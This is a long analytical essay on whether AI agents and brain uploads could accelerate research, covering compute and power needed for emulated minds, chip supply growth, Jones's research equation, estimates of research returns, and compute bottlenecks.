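An experiment with present-day AI shows the difficulty. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. At first the work was easy to divide, because there were hundreds of separate tests to pass and each copy picked a different one. Then the copies tried to compile Linux, a large operating system, which was effectively a single task. Every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so the 16 copies achieved no more than one would have.

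Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files in Linux, chosen at random, and leaving the rest to the new one. The copies could then find different bugs in different files. He also gave some of them special jobs, such as merging duplicated code, making the compiler faster or criticising its design. So at least part of the duplication came from how he had organised the work, and a better division of labour removed it, though a person had to think of that division.

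The team finished a compiler of 100,000 lines in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. This weakens Hall's 2009 assumption that AI would probably be no better at programming than at other mental work. He reasoned that if programming were easy to automate, programmers would already have had far more powerful assistants. But the model could not make one component, needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs, small enough to fit the space allowed, so the finished compiler relies on an existing program for that step. More copies would not have helped, because all 16 had the same gap in their abilities, whereas a human team could have hired someone who knew how to write the component.

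There is some evidence that AI systems produce a narrower range of ideas than groups of people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares the two in five datasets from earlier studies. In one, 42 Dutch students thought of 774 unusual uses for objects and the language model GPT-3 produced 781. In all five, the AI's ideas resembled one another more than the people's did, though the difference ranged from small to very large. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now several years old, and inventing products or uses for objects is very different from designing chips.

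Each additional copy of an uploaded mind might add less than the one before. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that, in a study of essays, each additional AI essay contributed fewer new ideas than each additional human essay, and the gap widened as the collections grew. If research worked the same way, the ten-thousandth copy would add much less than the tenth. Yudkowsky describes a more extreme possible future in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Going from a thousand copies to a million would then help no more than going from one to a thousand.

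Scanning a thousand different specialists would provide much of the range that a thousand copies of one specialist lack. Copies of the same person could also study different subjects. A fast enough upload could master a new subject in days, and copies made of it afterwards would share what it had learned. Skills that people learn by handling laboratory equipment would take longer.

How much duplication matters depends on whether it gets worse as the copies multiply. If 99 of every 100 copies always repeat what another has done, the acceleration would be delayed by four to five years in the example where the number of copies doubles every year. If the useful share keeps falling, as it did with the essays, the loss is more serious, and economists represent it by an exponent, λ, less than one. In the worst case, extra copies would soon add almost nothing, and any further acceleration would have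 to come from faster or different minds.

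## The computing, power and chips needed to run digital workers

Copying an upload costs almost nothing, but each copy needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs. Estimates of the computation needed to run a mind span a factor of ten billion, from less than one present-day AI chip can provide to far more than all the chips in the world can.

### How much computation a brain does

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates how much computing an upload would need at several levels of detail, and AI Impacts (2015) lists three of the results. A program that represents each neuron only by the signals it sends and receives would need about 10^18 (a billion billion) arithmetic operations a second. One that also follows the electrical currents inside each neuron would need about 10^22, and one that adds the concentrations of chemicals in the cells would need about 10^25.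 Most of the experts at the workshop that led to the paper expected one of these levels to be enough.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith instead asked how much computation would be enough to do the tasks a brain can do, using whatever software worked best. After consulting more than 30 experts, he judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10 per cent.

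Carlsmith's main method was to count the brain's mechanisms. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. If each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and each signal takes 1 to 100 operations to process, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He also scaled up from parts of the brain whose work machines can already do, looked at how much information neurons send one another, and calculated an upper limit from physics. AI Impacts estimated about 10^16 to 3×10^17 operations a second by comparing how quickly brains and computers move signals between their parts. It assumed, without investigating, that both have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic.

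These estimates are so far apart mainly because they leave out different things. Suppose a brain has 10^15 synapses and a program does one operation each time a signal arrives at a synapse, which happens about once a second at each synapse. That takes 10^15 operations a second. If the program instead updates every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a signal has arrived, it needs 10^18. Dividing each neuron into many small pieces, each with its own voltages and equations, multiplies the work by thousands.

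Physics gives some reason to doubt that the highest figures are necessary. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and at body temperature the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7×10^21 erasures a second. A simulation at 10^25 operations a second would perform more than a thousand operations for every bit the brain could erase. Nearly all of this work would reproduce chemistry that does no computing. However, researchers who don't know which parts of the chemistry matter may have to simulate all of it, so the first uploads could need far more computation than later ones.

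### Brain emulation so far

Neuroscientists are still working with insects and small pieces of mouse brain. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple equation. When they activated the simulated neurons that respond to sugar, activity spread to neurons that control feeding, as it does in a real fly. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and over a million times the volume of that sample.

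A wiring diagram is also far from an upload. It shows which neurons connect, but does not directly record how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change as the animal learns. An uploaded engineer who could not form new memories would be of little use in research.

The scans and biological knowledge needed to emulate a human brain on a supercomputer do not exist, but a shortage of computing power has not held this work back. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations a second in 2019 at the earliest, and the American machine Frontier did so in 2022.

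### How many uploads the world's chips could run

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures the world's supply of AI chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100 chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its *AI Chip Sales* counts a chip as two H100s if it does twice as many operations a second as one H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running.

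The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as large, in line with the recent trend, they added another 33 million, bringing the total to roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates an H100 at about 2×10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers and half as many with 16-bit numbers. The table below uses 10^15. It also uses 1.1 kilowatts of power per H100-equivalent, including cooling, based on the data centres that OpenAI rents, which had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

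| Operations per second for one mind | H100-equivalents per mind | Minds the world's chips could run | Power per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 1 | 50 million | 1.1 kilowatts |
| 10^18 (signals between neurons) | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 10^22 (currents inside neurons) | 10 million | 5 | 11 gigawatts |
| 10^25 (chemistry of the cells) | 10 billion | none | 11,000 gigawatts |

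Each of these minds would draw at least 55 times as much power as a brain. At 10^22 operations a second, one upload would draw about a third of New York State's peak demand, which Epoch AI puts at around 31 gigawatts. At 10^25 operations a second, one upload would need 200 times the world's stock of chips and about three times the electricity the world generates.

At the 10^18 figure, AI chips could run 50,000 uploads, more than Hall's 30,000 researchers, but only if every other use of the chips stopped. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run 1,700. At the 10^15 figure, the total would be 50 million uploads, equal to about 1.4 per cent of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. If these uploads could work all 168 hours of the week, they would work as many hours as 210 million people with 40-hour jobs.

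Fifty million is probably too many, because that estimate leaves out memory. Storing the strength of 10^14 synapses at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. An upload that kept all its synapses in the chips' fast memory would need 1,250 H100s, however little arithmetic it did, so the world's chips could hold only about 40,000 uploads. Slower, cheaper memory might be enough for synapses that are seldom active. Carlsmith's figure may still apply to a machine that matches a brain's abilities without storing any particular person's synapses.

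Making an upload run faster is harder than running more copies of it. AI chips get much of their power by doing many calculations at the same time, which suits running more copies. An upload spread over a thousand chips has to pass signals among them every millisecond or so of its own time. If it thought a thousand times as fast as a person, that would be every microsecond of real time, which is about as long as a message takes to travel between chips across a data centre. The argument that uploads would double their speed with every generation of computers therefore depends on faster communication as well as more arithmetic.

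The chip supply is growing exponentially, which limits how much an error in these estimates would change the date. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in the computation an upload needs changes when the world will have enough chips for a given number of uploads by only 2.4 years. If each upload needed 10^22 operations a second, the world would have enough chips for 30,000 uploads in about nine years instead of now. But a shortage of power would probably stop this growth first. Even if chips were then twenty times as efficient as today's, 30,000 such uploads would draw about 16,000 gigawatts, more than four times the world's present electricity generation.

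### What present AI systems cost

An AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, does not have to simulate a brain, so the computing and power it needs are a poor guide to what an upload would need. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that a free chatbot does roughly 10^14 operations to answer a message. On Carlsmith's figure, a brain does that many in a tenth of a second. Answering a 100-word message takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in under two minutes.

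Agents use much more energy. The International Energy Agency estimated that an agent's request with reasoning takes around 50 watt-hours, according to *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. That would run a human brain for two and a half hours. By that estimate, the agent uses less energy than the brain only if a person would need longer than that to do the same job.

The 100,000-line compiler that 16 copies of Claude wrote in two weeks cost just under $20,000, or about $3.70 an hour for each copy if they all worked without a break. If a skilled engineer costs an employer $100 an hour, the same money would buy 200 hours of an engineer's time. To finish the compiler in that time, the engineer would have to write 500 lines an hour, far more than anyone can keep up.

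Dividing that hourly price by the cost of renting a chip gives a rough limit on the chips each agent can use, and so an estimate of how many agents the world could run. According to news reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while the stock of chips it used grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, which would make it $2.60. An agent at $3.70 an hour can therefore use at most about 1.4 H100-equivalents, drawing 1.6 kilowatts, and the world's chips could run about 35 million such agents. The true number is probably higher, because the price of a model covers more than chip rental.

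That is more than a thousand times Hall's 30,000 researchers, but it is a number of agents, not of people's jobs. Writing a compiler also suits agents unusually well, because thousands of tests exist to check the result and many compilers have been written before. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and even at 4 per cent of an engineer's wage, an agent saves no money on a task it can't finish.

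### When a digital worker is worth running

Employers have a reason to use digital workers once these cost less per hour than people who do the same work equally well. In Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the rule takes account of the falling price of computers. A machine has to earn at least

(i + d) × P

a year, where P is its price, i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. If i is 5 per cent and prices halve every two and a half years, which makes d about 28 per cent, a machine that costs $100,000 has to earn $33,000 a year. Most of that covers the machine's own loss of value. Rapid progress in chips thus makes digital workers cheaper next year but gives employers a reason to wait before buying them this year.

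For the $100 an hour that an engineer costs, one could rent 38 H100-equivalents at $2.60 an hour each, which together perform about 4×10^16 operations a second. An upload that needed only 10^15 operations a second would cost $2.60 an hour, one that needed 10^18 would cost $2,600, and one that needed 10^22 would cost $26 million. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two and a half years. At that pace, the 10^18 upload would become cheaper than the engineer in about 12 years and the 10^22 upload in about 45. More efficient programs would shorten both times, as would uploading someone whose work is worth much more than $100 an hour.

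Today's AI agents have already crossed this threshold for many tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. OpenAI does not charge its staff those prices, so the figure is a better measure of the agents' usefulness than of their cost.

Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. They point out that even after AI reaches this threshold, companies might still employ people, because new technology spreads slowly or because regulations require them to.

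Hanson's model also assumes that builders can produce any number of machines instantly, so they keep adding digital workers until these earn no more than they cost. If the supply of chips is limited, employers bid against one another and the rent on chips rises. If an agent on 1.4 chips could fully replace a $100-an-hour engineer, an employer could pay up to about $70 an hour for each chip, 27 times the present price. Chips would go to the most valuable work first, and the number of digital workers would depend on how many chips factories could make and power stations could run.

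### How fast the supply of chips is growing

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Its earlier, often quoted estimate of a doubling every seven months covered the period from 2022, so it included the surge after ChatGPT appeared, when sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are too weak to rule out chance or a pause between chip generations.

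Part of this growth comes from better chips. The performance of a single chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that pace continued, growth in the number of chips sold would account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. Total operations per second may understate growth in the capacity to run agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips. By a measure in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that includes these, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

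Memory and packaging appear to have limited the production of AI chips more than processors have. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in quantity, and packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both, but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced processor production. Manufacturers could therefore switch much of their processor production from phones and computers to AI, but they have little high-bandwidth memory to divert and have to build new plants to make more. In December 2025 an executive of Micron, one of the three memory makers, called the gap between demand and supply the largest he had seen in 25 years.

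Chips also need electricity. AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, and data centres' power demand has roughly doubled every year. Ostrovsky reports that developers have had to wait for grid connections and have turned to building gas-fired power stations on site. One company, xAI, brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days this way. Electricity costs much less than the chips that use it, so operators can afford expensive power, and Ostrovsky expects American supply to keep up. If the trend continues, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, nearly as much as all of the country's industry used on average in 2025.

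The grid may have more room than its peak load suggests. If data centres partly shut down when demand peaks, cutting their yearly consumption by a quarter of one per cent, the American grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare. Operators have so far found this technically difficult, particularly while training a model.

Local opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American data centres between late March and June 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research group. That total overstates the effect on world capacity, since a delayed project may still open and a developer who loses one site can look for another. The New York Times, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, described protests over electricity prices, water and the environment, and expected data centres to be a major issue in the November 2026 elections. Even so, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every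 ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The same organisation concluded in August 2026, from a study of Anthropic's expansion, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Money could still become a limit within a few years. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, and the largest cloud companies had been raising their spending by about 70 per cent a year. If total spending rose at that rate, it would exceed today's world output in less than nine years, so the growth must slow well before then unless the economy grows much faster.

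## How much harder each further improvement becomes

Chips and power limit how many digital workers can do research. Their progress also depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. If the difficulty rises quickly enough, progress slows even when machines do all the work.

### Jones's research equation

Most models of automated research use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Earlier theory had made an economy's growth rate proportional to the amount of research. Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had risen enormously during the twentieth century while the growth rate had not. In the notation now common, his equation is

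dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of a technology, L is research labour and δ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ accounts for the loss from people working in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year, but if λ is 0.5, it multiplies progress by only 1.4. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same researchers improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks as efficiency grows.

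With a fixed human workforce and any β above 0, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes two years, the next three take four, eight and sixteen. Efficiency never stops rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero. Exponential progress therefore needs an exponentially growing workforce. In the long run, efficiency then grows r times as fast as the workforce, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. If r is 2 and the number of researchers doubles every twenty years, efficiency doubles every ten.

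### When the researchers are programs

Now let A be the number of digital workers that a unit of compute can run, and let C be the amount of compute. The research workforce is then L = C·A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the growth equation dx/dt = k·x^p with p = 1 + λ − β. A one per cent rise in efficiency adds one per cent to the workforce, which raises the rate of progress by λ per cent. New ideas also become harder to find, which lowers the rate by β per cent. Growth is faster than exponential when λ exceeds β, that is, when r is greater than 1. The table below shows three cases with λ = 1. In each, the first doubling of A takes a year.

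| β | r | What each doubling of A does to the growth rate | First four doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | raises it by 41 per cent | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | leaves it unchanged | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | halves it | 1, 2, 4, 8 |

With β = 0.5, efficiency becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. Growth can accelerate more slowly at the same r if λ is lower. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by only 19 per cent, and efficiency becomes infinite after 6.3 years.

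The condition r > 1 assumes that a one per cent gain in efficiency yields one per cent more research labour. Cunningham and colleagues treat this link as a separate elasticity and multiply it by the effect of AI on research. If the gain yielded only half a per cent more labour, r would have to exceed 2. This matters because most of the data on software measure how efficiently AI systems are trained, not how efficiently they run. According to Forethought, the usual rules for balancing a model's size against its training data imply that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model two to four times as efficient to run. At the lower end of that range, the elasticity is one half.

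### The research behind Moore's law

If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates for a long time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Jones, Nicholas Bloom and two other economists collected such figures in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and chips are their best-known case. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year, doubling every two years. To measure research effort, the economists added up the research spending of Intel and other makers of chips and chip-making equipment, then divided it by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, the industry came to need 18 times as many researchers to keep up the same pace, and progress per researcher fell by about 7 per cent a year.

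Effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while density doubled about 21 times, so r is about 5. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2 and each doubling of density took 14 per cent more work than the one before. This is close to the 10 per cent that Hanson's rough figures for the growth of science implied. By Jones's equation, if the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, density would have doubled ten times by 2014, making chips about a thousand times as dense instead of about three million times.

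An r of 5 is far above the threshold for an intelligence explosion, although writers often cite the 18-fold rise as evidence against one. If each doubling were 14 per cent harder than the last, Yudkowsky's series would reach infinity after about 4.7 years instead of 4.

The figure of 5 depends heavily on who counts as a chip researcher. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that when a field is new, narrow measures of effort often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a smaller base. Physicists and materials scientists outside the chip companies also contributed to denser chips. If their numbers grew more slowly, total effort rose less than 18-fold and r is above 5. Bloom and his colleagues knew of the problem. They wanted to include the falling price of light but left it out because they could not decide how much of the research on generators,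 fluorescent bulbs and LEDs to count.

For the whole American economy, they estimated an r of only 0.32. Efficiency here means total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. It grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27. Erdil and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the same data and got about 0.25.

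These estimates agree because they rest on the same two series, which are poor evidence that research drives productivity. When Erdil and colleagues tested whether measured research effort influenced productivity, they found a relationship that would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time if it had no influence. They also could not separate λ from β, because the two series rose so nearly in step that 66 years of data are only about as useful as three years for that purpose. An economist who already believes that research raises productivity can still use the data to estimate by how much.

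### Estimates for software

Software is closer to the question, since better programs let the same chips run more digital workers. Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted each gain in its playing strength into the increase in computing time that would have had the same effect, and they measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. Their full statistical model gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The results differ so much because simple division can mislead when λ is low and growth has been unsteady. For Stockfish, λ was about 0.39, and efficiency jumped in 2020, when developers added a small neural network.

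The chess estimate of r is just below the threshold of 1, but its margin of error includes 1. The estimate may also be biased, because developers might run more tests when they expect progress. Each test uses a computer, so this r describes the returns to experiments at least as much as to thinking.

For four other fields, the researchers knew only the average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They began with a range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and used each field's single data point to narrow it. Two of the fields belong to AI: computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. The others are linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate resources under fixed constraints, and SAT solvers, which look for ways to satisfy long lists of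 logical conditions. The rate for SAT solvers is particularly rough, because Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the two-year doubling of Moore's law and another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

Language models matter most here. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for them in two ways. The first, which counts published papers, gives a central estimate above 1. The second uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With compute weighted two-thirds and staff one-third, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of training language models grew about threefold a year, so r is about 0.96.

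| Technology | Measure of research effort | Best estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | research spending divided by wages | about 5 | not available |
| US economy | research spending divided by wages | 0.25 to 0.32 | not available |
| Stockfish | tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
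| Reinforcement learning | authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Language models | OpenAI's compute and staff | 0.96 | not available |

Most of the software estimates are near 1, where they are least informative. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess result the most weight and concludes that the data are not strong evidence for runaway growth from software alone, though they don't rule it out. Model builders still have to choose a value. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its economic effects, uses 1.25 and treats β as uncertain by about a factor of ten.

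Ho and Whitfill explain why their estimates of r could be too low or too high. OpenAI's researchers borrow ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including universities would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimates. But research also needs experiments. If the compute for experiments stayed fixed while digital workers multiplied, Ho and Whitfill would cut each estimate to about a third, which puts them all below 1.

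### A simulation of full automation

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025, largely from estimates by Erdil and colleagues, that the returns to software research might be high enough for progress to accelerate without new chips. In the Forethought paper mentioned earlier, Davidson and Houlden then simulated how fast and how far that progress would go.

They started with the 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI systems more capable, which they judged to be worth as much again. Including improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, raised the figure to 4. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger computers, for which they can find algorithms that nobody had looked for before. Finally, they lowered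 it to 1.2 because they expected the easiest improvements to be gone by 2030.

Each adjustment has a reason, but several are guesses, and together they moved the estimate from 1.4 up to 4 and back down to 1.2. If the adjustment for greater capability had multiplied the estimate by 1.7 instead of 2, as small machine-learning experiments suggest, with the rest unchanged, the result would be close to 1. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. They give equal probability to equal percentage changes within that range, which by itself makes the chance that r exceeds 1 about 58 per cent.

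The simulation begins when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Its other main assumptions are:

- Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The company's compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality.
- Software can improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before it reaches a limit.
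- Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, so that r reaches zero at the limit.

Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limit a massive uncertainty. They guess that training the first such system would take about 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. AI training would therefore have to become roughly four factors of ten more efficient to match human learning. They add another 4 to 10 factors of ten for gains beyond human efficiency, because people learn from few and badly chosen examples and evolution did not perfect the brain.

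They report how many years of recent AI progress, from hardware and software together, would fit into a shorter time:

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57 per cent | 41 per cent |
| At least 10 years | 18 per cent | 12 per cent |

They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software alone must advance six years to count as three years of AI progress. It would do this within a year by running six times as fast throughout, with no acceleration. Ten years of AI progress would require a twentyfold speed. The assumed range of starting speeds, 2 to 32 times, gives a 60 per cent chance of at least sixfold and a 17 per cent chance of at least twentyfold. The simulated chances of three and ten years of progress within a year are almost the same, at 57 and 18 per cent. Over a full year,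 the runs that accelerate must therefore roughly cancel out those that slow down or reach the limit, and the simulated chances mostly reflect the guess about the starting speed.

The feedback loop has more effect on the four-month figures. If progress continued at a constant speed, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be about 21 per cent instead of 41, and ten years' progress would be impossible. In some runs, therefore, progress accelerates steeply for a short time. With every assumption at its median, however, it accelerates only slightly. In that case, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after software has completed a sixth of its available doublings, and by then progress is at most about a third faster than it was just after the initial jump.

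In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then rises to 32 per cent, partly because Davidson and Houlden also assume a higher r and a more distant limit. They call the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

### From people to machines, and beyond the data

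All these estimates describe growing numbers of human researchers, and machines might do better or worse. An expanding industry may have to hire less able people, so its effective research effort rises less than its headcount. Copies of one excellent researcher would not have this problem. Making researchers think faster also helps more than adding researchers. With the median values in Davidson and Houlden's model, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast.

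The effect of greater intelligence on r is harder to estimate. Ho and Whitfill note that there is little evidence on whether a researcher who is twice as clever contributes as much as two ordinary researchers, or more. A larger contribution would raise r. But if research aims to increase intelligence rather than efficiency, progress so far has probably been slower than the efficiency figures suggest, which would lower r.

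Jones wrote his equation for an economy in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Chip research took 43 years to grow 18-fold, but the simulation multiplies research labour by 900 at the start. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. If λ is 1 and efficiency doubles every six months, a million times as many researchers would double it every 16 seconds, too little time to finish even a short experiment. With λ at 0.39, as for Stockfish, they would double it every 20 hours. The two values might fit slow historical growth almost equally well, so we cannot determine from past data which to use after such a jump.

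Ho and Whitfill describe a model by the economist Phil Trammell that avoids this. In it, the current state of the software limits how fast it can improve, however many researchers there are. They add that the model's parameters are harder to estimate than those of Jones's equation. They would prefer experiments to more statistical analysis of old data. One such experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software.

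### Another explanation for the slowdown

Economists disagree about whether ideas get harder to find. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, observes that people who forecast the effects of AI almost always use Jones's approach, although many growth theorists prefer a rival one. In the rival theory, a constant number of researchers can improve the production of any one good by the same percentage every year indefinitely. A growing population also invents more kinds of goods, and each kind needs its own researchers. Total research therefore rises while research per product and the growth rate stay the same, even if ideas about any one product have not become harder to find.

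Bloom and his colleagues tried to settle the matter by showing that research effort also had to rise for individual products, including chips. Aghion and other defenders of the rival theory replied that this finding is consistent with their account. A product may eventually become too hard to improve, but companies then replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement. Other writers attribute the fall in research productivity to growing bureaucracy, or to competition over existing wealth that absorbs the extra effort. If bureaucracy explains much of the fall, β is lower than it appears, and digital workers who avoided the bureaucracy would make faster progress than the estimates of r imply.

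Trammell himself thinks that harder ideas explain most of the slowdown. He also found a serious problem in almost every version of the rival theory. If researchers improve each product faster when they concentrate on fewer, and enough of the old products can make up for a lack of new ones, a country could produce unlimited output almost at once by cutting the number of products towards zero. Any country or large company could have tried something like this long ago.

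Trammell sees two ways to repair the theory. The first is that there may be a maximum rate at which any team, however large, can improve one product. Machines that build more machines would then still make the economy grow faster than exponentially, but it would not become infinitely large at any finite date. If the maximum rate were 2 per cent a year, the growth rate of a fully automated economy would double only about every 35 years. The second is that people may have wasted most of their research on needless variety. Automated researchers who coordinated better could then produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no cleverer or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. He considers the second explanation much less plausible.

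## Experiments, training runs and factories that extra thinking does not replace

Trammell's maximum rate of improvement could plausibly arise in AI research because people find out whether most ideas work by trying them, and trials use chips and take time. A company with a million digital researchers and no more chips than before might have far more ideas than it could test.

### Substitutes and complements

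Suppose every improvement takes one idea and one experiment. A laboratory that can run 1,000 experiments a year will then make at most 1,000 improvements a year, however many thinkers it has. Economists call such inputs complements. Now suppose that ten hours of thought can always replace one experiment, perhaps by showing in advance that an idea would fail. Thought and experiments are then substitutes, and more thinkers can keep research going without more chips to run experiments.

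Most real cases lie in between, and economists describe them by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes one per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The usual formula for total research effort is

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

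Here K is the compute for experiments, L is the amount of thinking and γ is the weight of compute. The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level when compute stays fixed and γ is one half.

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
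| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | about 320,000 | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the case in the second row, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At that speed, a year of progress would still take only 12 days. But research effort could not rise any further, so if ideas kept getting harder to find, progress would slow again.

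The ceiling of about 30 depends on a formula that treats both inputs alike. With the same weights, the formula also implies that unlimited compute could speed up today's human researchers only 32-fold. It would have given the same limit decades ago, when researchers had a tiny fraction of today's compute. A limit that always lies 32-fold above the present is hard to believe, so the formula may not hold over such a wide range.

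### What the spending of AI companies shows

The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They combined the formula above with Jones's research equation and asked when software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
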